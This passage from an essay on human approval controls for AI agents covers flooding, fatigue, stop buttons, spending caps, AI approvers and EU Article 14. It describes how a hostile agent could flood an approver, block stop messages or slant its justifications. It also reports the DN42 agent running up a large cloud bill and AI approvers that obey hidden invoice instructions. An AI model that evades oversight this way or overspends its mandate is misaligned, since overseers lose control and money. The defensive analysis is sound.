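An agent without a robot may be able to pay a person to do a physical task. RentAHuman, a marketplace where software can hire people for such tasks, opened in February 2026. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. RentAHuman's description on the website of its investor Y Combinator mentions an AI-managed laundromat, but the company is seeking customers and has reason to present its experiments favorably.

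Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined the 303 job posts publicly visible on the site on 20 February, 99 of which came through channels meant for software. The median pay across the site was $25. One post offered $60 for help with a login code, and four were for posing as another person.

The 99 posts made through software channels did not necessarily come from agents. A person can use those channels too, and the researchers could not rule out a human operator behind the accounts that looked most like agents. They found no case of an attacker hijacking an agent to post a job. Workers had even less information than the researchers, because the site labeled 300 of the 303 posts as coming from a human, including all 99 of these.

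The market was also smaller than it looked. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads, but Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site's similar total of 12,049 matched the number of places for workers in the 303 posts in their data. Workers had filled 295 of those places. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

Software can now offer strangers money for physical work, but few seem to have been hired in the site's first weeks, and none of these sources reports anyone paid to press a confirmation button. A stranger would also have to reach the manager's desk and know her PIN. A colleague who already works in the room would have an easier time, as would someone hired to impersonate the manager when the service registers a new device. A company can prepare for both by locking devices away, requiring a fingerprint or PIN, and checking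 identity carefully at registration.

### Lost devices and absent approvers

Each safeguard against misuse makes it more likely that nobody can approve a legitimate payment, because devices break, batteries run out and managers go on holiday. An attacker can also block approval. TU Darmstadt's *Touchscreens* describes research from 2022 in which interference through a phone's charging socket could make the screen ignore real touches.

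Systems usually treat an unanswered request as rejected. Sambrook and Sovio's system does this when no operator answers in time. This keeps the money safe, but the supplier doesn't get paid.

Attackers can also use an approver's absence as a pretext. In one of the wallet experiments by Breckenridge and colleagues, the attacker sent emails posing as the owner, who was supposedly offline until Monday and wanted a transfer that day. The attacker then sent two more emails giving permission, without being able to see whether the agent had asked for it. Appointing a deputy in advance, with a separate registered device, means that nobody has to accept an absent manager's word by email.

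Spare devices and deputies make approval easier for both legitimate users and thieves. Suppose that each device is unavailable 2% of the time and held by an attacker 0.1% of the time, and that these events are independent.

| Devices needed to approve | Nobody can approve | An attacker can approve |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 2% | 0.1% |
| Either of two | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Both of two | 3.96% | 0.0001% |
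| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.0003% |

Adding a spare device makes an outage 50 times less likely but doubles the attacker's chances. Requiring two out of three devices makes both outages and successful attacks less likely than with a single device, but two people have to approve each payment. Real failures are less independent than these figures imply, especially if all the devices are the same model or kept in the same drawer.

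A missing device is dangerous for as long as the service still accepts it, so Yubico advises owners to deregister lost keys promptly. It adds that people who use a key often tend to notice its loss sooner. A spare kept in a safe could be missing for months before anyone notices, so someone should check on it regularly.

The pressure to bypass a gate is greatest in an emergency. If a company's servers fail at 3 a.m. and the agent's proposed repair needs approval, the engineer on call will want a way past the usual rules. An attacker may stage an emergency to get the same access. A sealed emergency device is safer than a shared administrator password, particularly if it works only for a few kinds of repair, alerts several people when someone uses it, and stops working after an hour. Without an expiry, emergency access can stay on long after anyone needs it, as it did at the Triton plant, where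 the key was left in the "PROGRAM" position.

### Starting and stopping

Controls that stop an agent need the opposite design from controls that let it act. A mistaken approval can lose the company $4,800, while a missed one usually causes a delay, so approval should be hard to give, with a PIN, a readable display and perhaps a second person. Stopping should be easy because failing to stop the agent may let damage continue, and stopping it by mistake usually just causes a delay. Factories put large red stop buttons within reach of anyone near a dangerous machine and don't require identification to press them.

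A hostile agent has to forge an approval to start an action, but it can defeat a stop command just by blocking the message. The protocol by Breckenridge and colleagues prevents forgery but doesn't guarantee delivery, so a stop button that sends its signal through the agent's computer is useless if the agent controls that computer.

The stop has to work somewhere the agent can't interfere. Someone can cut the agent's network connection or tell the bank to reject its credentials. In Ganesan's design, canceling an agent's access at the company's identity provider also destroys the corresponding keys. A company can also give the agent permissions that expire every few minutes unless a separate system renews them. Blocking that system's messages would then stop the agent instead of keeping it running.

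The company can accept some false or malicious stops if restarting is quick, but restarting should require the harder kind of confirmation because it lets the agent act again.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do harm. Suppose the manager approves a transfer into the company's account and then a payment out of it. If someone halts the agent between the two, or a hostile agent discards the first approval and delivers the second, the account may be overdrawn even though she approved both steps. Breckenridge and colleagues leave such sequences to the service, which can present the two steps as one request and carry out both or neither.

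## How well people confirm, and which actions should need it

A confirmation device passes on whatever the person decides, so its value depends on how often people notice that a request is wrong. Researchers can measure this by altering payments on people's computers, sending the altered details to a separate device, and counting how many people still approve. A team at Queensland University of Technology in Australia ran such an experiment on online banking long before AI agents existed.

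AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008), built a simulated bank and asked participants to play its customers. For each transfer, the bank texted the participant the destination account number and a one-time code. The participant was supposed to check the number, then copy the code into the bank's web page. In some transfers the researchers changed the account number, as malware might, so the text showed an account the participant had not chosen. Electronic Payments International reported the results.

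| Change to the account number | Altered transfers that got through | Altered transfers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more digits | 21% | 79% |
| One digit | 61% | 39% |

The participants had a separate device with an accurate display, and they had to copy a code, which takes more effort than pressing a button. They still approved about a fifth of the crude changes and most of the subtle ones. This discouraging result is the most direct human evidence on physically separate confirmation.

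The figures may not carry over exactly to real use. The participants were playing a role and had none of their own money at stake, which could have made them careless. Thieves are also limited in which account numbers they can use. Many account numbers contain check digits, so changing one digit usually produces an invalid number, and a thief would need a real account whose number happens to look similar. Lookalike cryptocurrency addresses are easier to get, because anyone can keep generating new addresses until one resembles a familiar one.

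The procedure may have contributed to the misses, because participants had to copy the code to finish the transfer but did not have to read the account number. A device with a trusted keypad would instead require the finance manager to type the account number herself. That might catch more alterations, provided she copies the number from the supplier's original invoice and not from a screen the agent controls. The Queensland experiment did not test this method.

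The approval rates that developers of coding agents can collect are a poor measure of how many harmful requests users miss. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.99% of requests, barely less than the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. A company can learn more by planting a few false requests, such as payments to a lookalike account that it owns, and counting how many its staff approve. Airports test screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

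### Fatigue and flooding

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many harmless requests. The Therac-25 operators who kept pressing "P" are an example. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its developer guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that "routing every agent action through human review produces rubber-stamp approvals". AWS gives no measurements, and the Queensland experiment does not show how the catch rate changes over a working day.

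Flooding is a deliberate attack in which an agent sends many requests in the hope that the person will approve one by mistake. It can work even on someone who never gets tired. If she misses a harmful request with probability *q*, and her decisions are independent, the chance that she approves at least one of *n* harmful requests is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Chance of missing one request | At least one of 3 gets through | At least one of 20 gets through |
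|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 21%, the Queensland rate for crude changes | 51% | 99% |
| 61%, the rate for one-digit changes | 94% | Over 99.9% |

Real decisions are not independent. A manager who has just rejected two strange payments will probably look harder at the third, or she may get annoyed and click whatever makes the messages stop.

Kodathala and colleagues tested flooding on a simulated approver that missed details at rates they had chosen. With no limit on requests, flooding succeeded every time.

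They then turned on their gateway's limits, which allow one waiting request per session and six calls per minute, merge identical requests, and lock the agent out after three refusals. Flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, depending on the policy. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78% for the default policy. The formula gives about the same success rate for a person who sees three harmful requests and misses one in five.

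A stricter gateway could lock the agent out after a single refusal, but then one mistake by the agent would stop the company's payments. None of the seven approval mechanisms the researchers could test for a limit on waiting requests had one, and in five runtimes a single reply from the model created 20 waiting requests. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which did well in their tests of binding, accepted 50 and relied on the surrounding software to set any limit.

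The same researchers simulated fatigue by making each request in a ten-task session increase the chance of a careless approval. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway never asked for confirmation and 35% when it asked about every action. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions the policy allowed without asking, so the approver did well on the requests it saw. The researchers warn that the ranking of the policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue.

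They also found an average of 0.75 requests per harmless benchmark task. At that rate, an agent doing 50 similar tasks a day would interrupt someone about 38 times.

### The DN42 scan

People can also approve a bad action when nobody is attacking them and the request is honest. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026), describes an AI agent that tried in May 2026 to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practice the routing techniques used on the internet. The agent said that its operator wanted an index of the network and had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's key for Amazon's cloud would expire.

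The agent planned to rent five servers, each with 48 virtual processors, and scan the network at about 20 gigabits per second. It posted the plan publicly, then stopped and asked the operator for permission. The operator replied "continue immediately without delay", according to Lebedel in *Why Human-in-the-Loop Fails as an AI Agent Guardrail*.

The agent then ran its setup template repeatedly, creating duplicate equipment each time. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of DN42 estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

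Lebedel, whose company sells a service that manages agents' credentials, sees the operator's reply as typical of people who face approval prompts all day. That may be true in general, but there is no evidence that this operator had seen many prompts. The expiring key explains "without delay" at least as well.

A physical button would not have prevented the bill, because the operator wanted the scan to go ahead and would have pressed it. A confirmation request that showed the highest possible cost per day might have helped, since that figure would probably have alarmed someone running a hobby project. An approval that covered only one run of the template would also have forced the agent to ask again before it created the duplicates.

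The operator later gave the agent a restricted key and limited its scans to 100 megabits per second, one two-hundredth of the originally planned rate. These limits work even if the operator never reads another request. But in the chat logs that Lan Tian published, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

### Explanations that persuade

The DN42 agent justified its large servers by citing redundancy and backup capacity. It apparently did not intend to deceive anyone, but an expert-sounding explanation can make an excessive plan seem reasonable, and a hostile agent could write such explanations on purpose.

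Conversations with language models can shift people's political opinions, but it's unclear how much this effect carries over to approvals. A manager checking whether an invoice names account 3310 or account 7725 can compare the numbers and has little need for the agent's view. Persuasion probably matters more when she has to judge whether an action is sensible, such as a 20-gigabit scan or an unusually large order. The agent could also convince her that the matter is too urgent for her to compare the numbers.

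Some closer evidence comes from studies of AI approvers, so it doesn't show what people would do. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which agents' justifications made AI monitors more likely to approve actions that broke the rules. In their own tests, language models mostly ignored the agent's explanation when they also had an accurate description of the action.

Recommendations differ on what the approval screen should show. AWS considers it a mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, and recommends including the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences. Kodathala and colleagues would hide the agent's explanation in a collapsed box or leave it out. AWS is right that a bare account number is hard to judge, but the payment system can supply much of the missing context by showing the manager the purchase order, the account it paid last time and the date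 someone changed the supplier's details. These facts would help her more than the agent's reasons, and the agent can't easily slant them unless it can edit the company's records.

### When asking is worth the cost

A confirmation takes time, so a company should ask for one only when the expected saving exceeds the cost. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *c* the chance that the person catches it if it is, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *k* the cost of asking. Confirmation pays when

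*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is harmful and the manager catches 80% of those, close to the Queensland result for crude changes. She spends 20 seconds on each request and her time costs $60 an hour, so *k* is about $0.33. Both the 1 in 10,000 and the 1 in 500 in the table's last row are invented.

| Payment | *p* | *c* | Expected saving | Worth $0.33? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
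| $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | $4.00 | Yes |
| $4,800 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | $0.38 | Barely |
| $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | $0.04 | No |
| $4,800, when the thief changes only one digit | 1 in 10,000 | 0.39 | $0.19 | No |
| $4,800 to an account that has just changed | 1 in 500 | 0.8 | $7.68 | Yes |

With the first set of numbers, confirmation is worth its cost only for payments above about $4,170, so the company in the invoice example, which asks about every payment above $1,000, would be asking too often. But a changed account number makes fraud much more likely. If the chance is 1 in 500, as in the last row, confirmation is worth its cost for anything above about $210. Asking about new and changed accounts would therefore use the manager's time better than lowering the limit on amounts.

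The same formula can estimate what a separate device adds to an ordinary prompt on the agent's computer. A prompt is useless when the agent can answer it for the manager. If the agent can do this in a fraction *f* of the harmful cases, and the manager spots problems equally well on either screen, the device saves an extra *p* × *c* × *f* × *L* per request. With *f* at 10%, that is $0.40 for a $50,000 payment and less than $0.04 for a $4,800 one. A $60 device that lasts for 1,000 requests costs $0.06 per request, so it would pay for itself on payments above $7,500.

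The right value of *f* depends on the cause of the harm. If the agent has misread an invoice, it won't try to forge her approval, and *f* is zero. If an intruder controls her computer, *f* could be close to 1. A company that worries mostly about mistakes should therefore spend its money on clearer requests. The case for buying devices is much stronger if the company expects skilled attackers.

The formula has weaknesses. Nobody knows *p* very well, and it is probably higher when *L* is higher, because attackers prefer large payments. The 20 seconds don't include the disruption to the manager's work or the delay if she is away. A loss that would bankrupt the company also deserves more caution than an average suggests, so it can be sensible to spend a few dollars to avoid an expected loss of one dollar.

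### How small requests weaken large ones

The calculation treats each request separately, but they all compete for the same person's attention. To see how this could matter, suppose the manager's catch rate starts at 80% and halves for every 40 requests she gets in a day. This rate of decline is invented, since no human study cited here measured it.

| Requests per day | Catch rate | Saving on a $50,000 payment | Smallest payment worth a request |
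|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | $3.36 | About $5,000 |
| 40 | 40% | $2.00 | About $8,300 |
| 80 | 20% | $1.00 | About $16,700 |
| 120 | 10% | $0.50 | About $33,300 |

Suppose the agent makes ten payments of $50,000 and 70 payments of $500 each day. If the company asks the manager to confirm only the large ones, she prevents an expected $33.64 of losses for $3.33 of her time, a net gain of about $30 a day. If it asks her to confirm all 80, her catch rate falls to 20%. She prevents an expected $10.00 of losses on the large payments and $0.70 on the small ones, but her time costs $26.67. This leaves the company about $16 a day worse off than if it had asked her to confirm none.

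The 70 extra requests take $23 of her time, and they also make her miss large frauds she would otherwise have caught. Each request therefore costs more than $0.33, and the cost rises with the number of requests the manager already gets. AWS's guidance lets agents read data freely but recommends a reviewer even for "low-risk writes". Following this advice for an agent that makes hundreds of small changes a day could cause the rubber-stamping that AWS warns about.

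Standing permissions reduce the number of requests, but the manager has to judge the actions in advance, when granting the permission. AWS advises limiting each permission to a particular command, set of parameters or resource, rather than covering every future action of a given type. It also advises excluding high-risk actions or asking for fresh confirmation at regular intervals.

### Caps, delays and ways to undo

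For most actions, asking a person to confirm won't be worthwhile, but those actions still need some protection. A spending cap can protect them without requiring anyone's attention, but only if the service checks the cap before spending the money. AWS's budget controls can act automatically, but they rely on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers found its access keys on a server and ran up $14,000 in charges for AI models in one day.

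The loss from runaway spending is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the time before someone stops it. If the agency's charges built up evenly, they came to about $583 an hour. An alarm that led to a shutdown within ten minutes would have limited the loss to about $100. Within minutes, AWS records requests to start a server or use a model, so a company can base its alarms on those records instead of waiting for the bill.

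Refusing the action is better still. The AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt, who described the agency's case, recommends blocking expensive types of server, because an agent "that can only launch small instances caps its own damage". With such a rule, AWS would have rejected the DN42 agent's five large servers whatever the operator said. The agent could still have started many small ones, so the rule works best with a limit on their number.

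Whoever a cap limits must also be unable to raise it. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* describes a developer at the security company OX Security who used up a month's budget for the coding tool Cursor within hours. He then found that he could raise the whole organization's limit to more than $1 million without being an administrator, and that the administrator received no notification. OX Security then built an attack in which a malicious link raised the limit through the developer's own copy of Cursor. Raising a cap is rare and potentially expensive, so it is a good candidate for physical confirmation.

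Some services have not let customers set a spending limit. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that thieves used a key stolen from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for three weeks in 2026. They consumed $600,000 of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. At the time, METR could not set a spending limit on a key, and its own experiments use so much computing that nobody noticed the extra activity.

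Delays protect against a different kind of mistake, one that people discover only later. If the bank holds a payment to a new account for a day, the manager can cancel it when the supplier says its details have not changed. A legitimate payment goes through after the hold without anyone having to do anything. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to discover the mistake. A one-hour hold on new servers would not have helped the DN42 operator if the cost only appeared on the bill a day later.

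Making an action reversible reduces *L*. Suppose deleting a database would cost $50,000, but the company can restore it from a backup for $500. With the earlier numbers, the expected saving from a confirmation falls from $4.00 to $0.04, so it's no longer worth asking. The company should still ask before anyone deletes the backup. Bank transfers and emails are much harder to take back than edits to a file, so there is more reason to ask the manager about them. AWS also reversed part of a loss when it cut the DN42 bill by 71%, but that depended on goodwill, which companies shouldn't count on.

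### A second person or an AI model

A second approver can catch what the first one misses. If each catches 80% of harmful payments and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. The second person adds 16 percentage points, which is worth $0.80 on a $50,000 payment and about $0.08 on a $4,800 one. If each person's time costs $0.33, the second approval is worth its cost only for payments above about $20,800. The threshold is probably higher in practice, because two people looking at the same screen tend to make the same mistakes.

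Companies already require a second person to approve powerful access. Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to its live systems after a service interruption that press reports had linked to an AI coding tool. Amazon blamed a role with the wrong permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. A second reviewer can catch this kind of error before it affects customers, and access changes are infrequent enough that the delay matters little.

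Some products now use an AI model to approve actions. Kodathala and colleagues point to Anthropic's Claude Code, where such a mode has become the default. In their experiment, language models caught 98% of attacks when they read an accurate description of the action. The researchers paid $8.48 for 6,120 decisions, or about a seventh of a cent each. The manager's 20 seconds cost roughly 240 times as much as one of these decisions.

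False alarms add to the cost because someone has to review each harmless request the model refuses. In the experiment, the models refused 16% of harmless requests, or about 2% without the refusals caused by placeholder text. If the manager spends 20 seconds on each refusal, the total cost is between $0.01 and $0.05 per request. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, a model that catches 98% would be worth using for payments above a threshold between $80 and $560, far below the $4,170 threshold for a person.

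The models would probably do worse against real attackers, who can keep trying until something works, because the researchers used only 23 prepared attacks. An AI approver may also read the same poisoned invoice as the agent and follow the same hidden instruction. AWS therefore recommends that fixed rules decide how risky an action is, with an optional model opinion that the rules can override. Sambrook and Sovio's experiments support this caution, because their AI judge approved every substituted file that had a plausible name.

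An AI approver is most useful for screening requests before they reach the manager. It can refuse suspicious requests or pass them to her, while fixed rules send her every payment that is large or goes to a new account. The company must not let the model's approval replace hers on those payments, because it could then no longer claim that a person had approved them, however accurate the model was.

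| Measure | What it changes | Good use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap enforced by the service | Limits *L* | Cloud spending, many small payments | Someone may be able to raise it |
| Delay | Gives people time to stop the action | Payments to new accounts | Useless if the warning comes too late |
| Way to undo | Reduces *L* | File edits, deletions | The agent may be able to reach the backup |
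| Second person | Raises *c* | Very large payments, changes to access rights | Both people may rely on the same false information |
| AI approver | Raises *c* at little cost | Filtering frequent requests | Can follow the same hidden instructions as the agent |

These measures also affect whether confirmation is worth requiring, because the formula should use the risk that remains after the easier ones are in place. In the invoice example, the bank could cap routine payments to known suppliers and let those within the cap through without asking anyone. The manager would use the device to confirm very large payments, new or changed accounts, the deletion of backups, and changes to the rules themselves, such as a higher cap or a newly registered device. That might mean a handful of requests on most days.

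### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law leaves most of these choices to companies. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and the setting where it is used.

The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. This requirement is the only part of the article that directly addresses rubber-stamping, and it sets no minimum catch rate.

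Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This rule is the closest Article 14 comes to requiring approval before an action. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't mention separate devices.

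Article 14 takes effect at the same time as the Act's logging rules, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It would generally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but the agent's users could click "Approve" on hundreds of rejections a day without breaking any numerical limit in the article. Their employer could test whether they were checking by planting a few obviously wrong rejections among the real ones.
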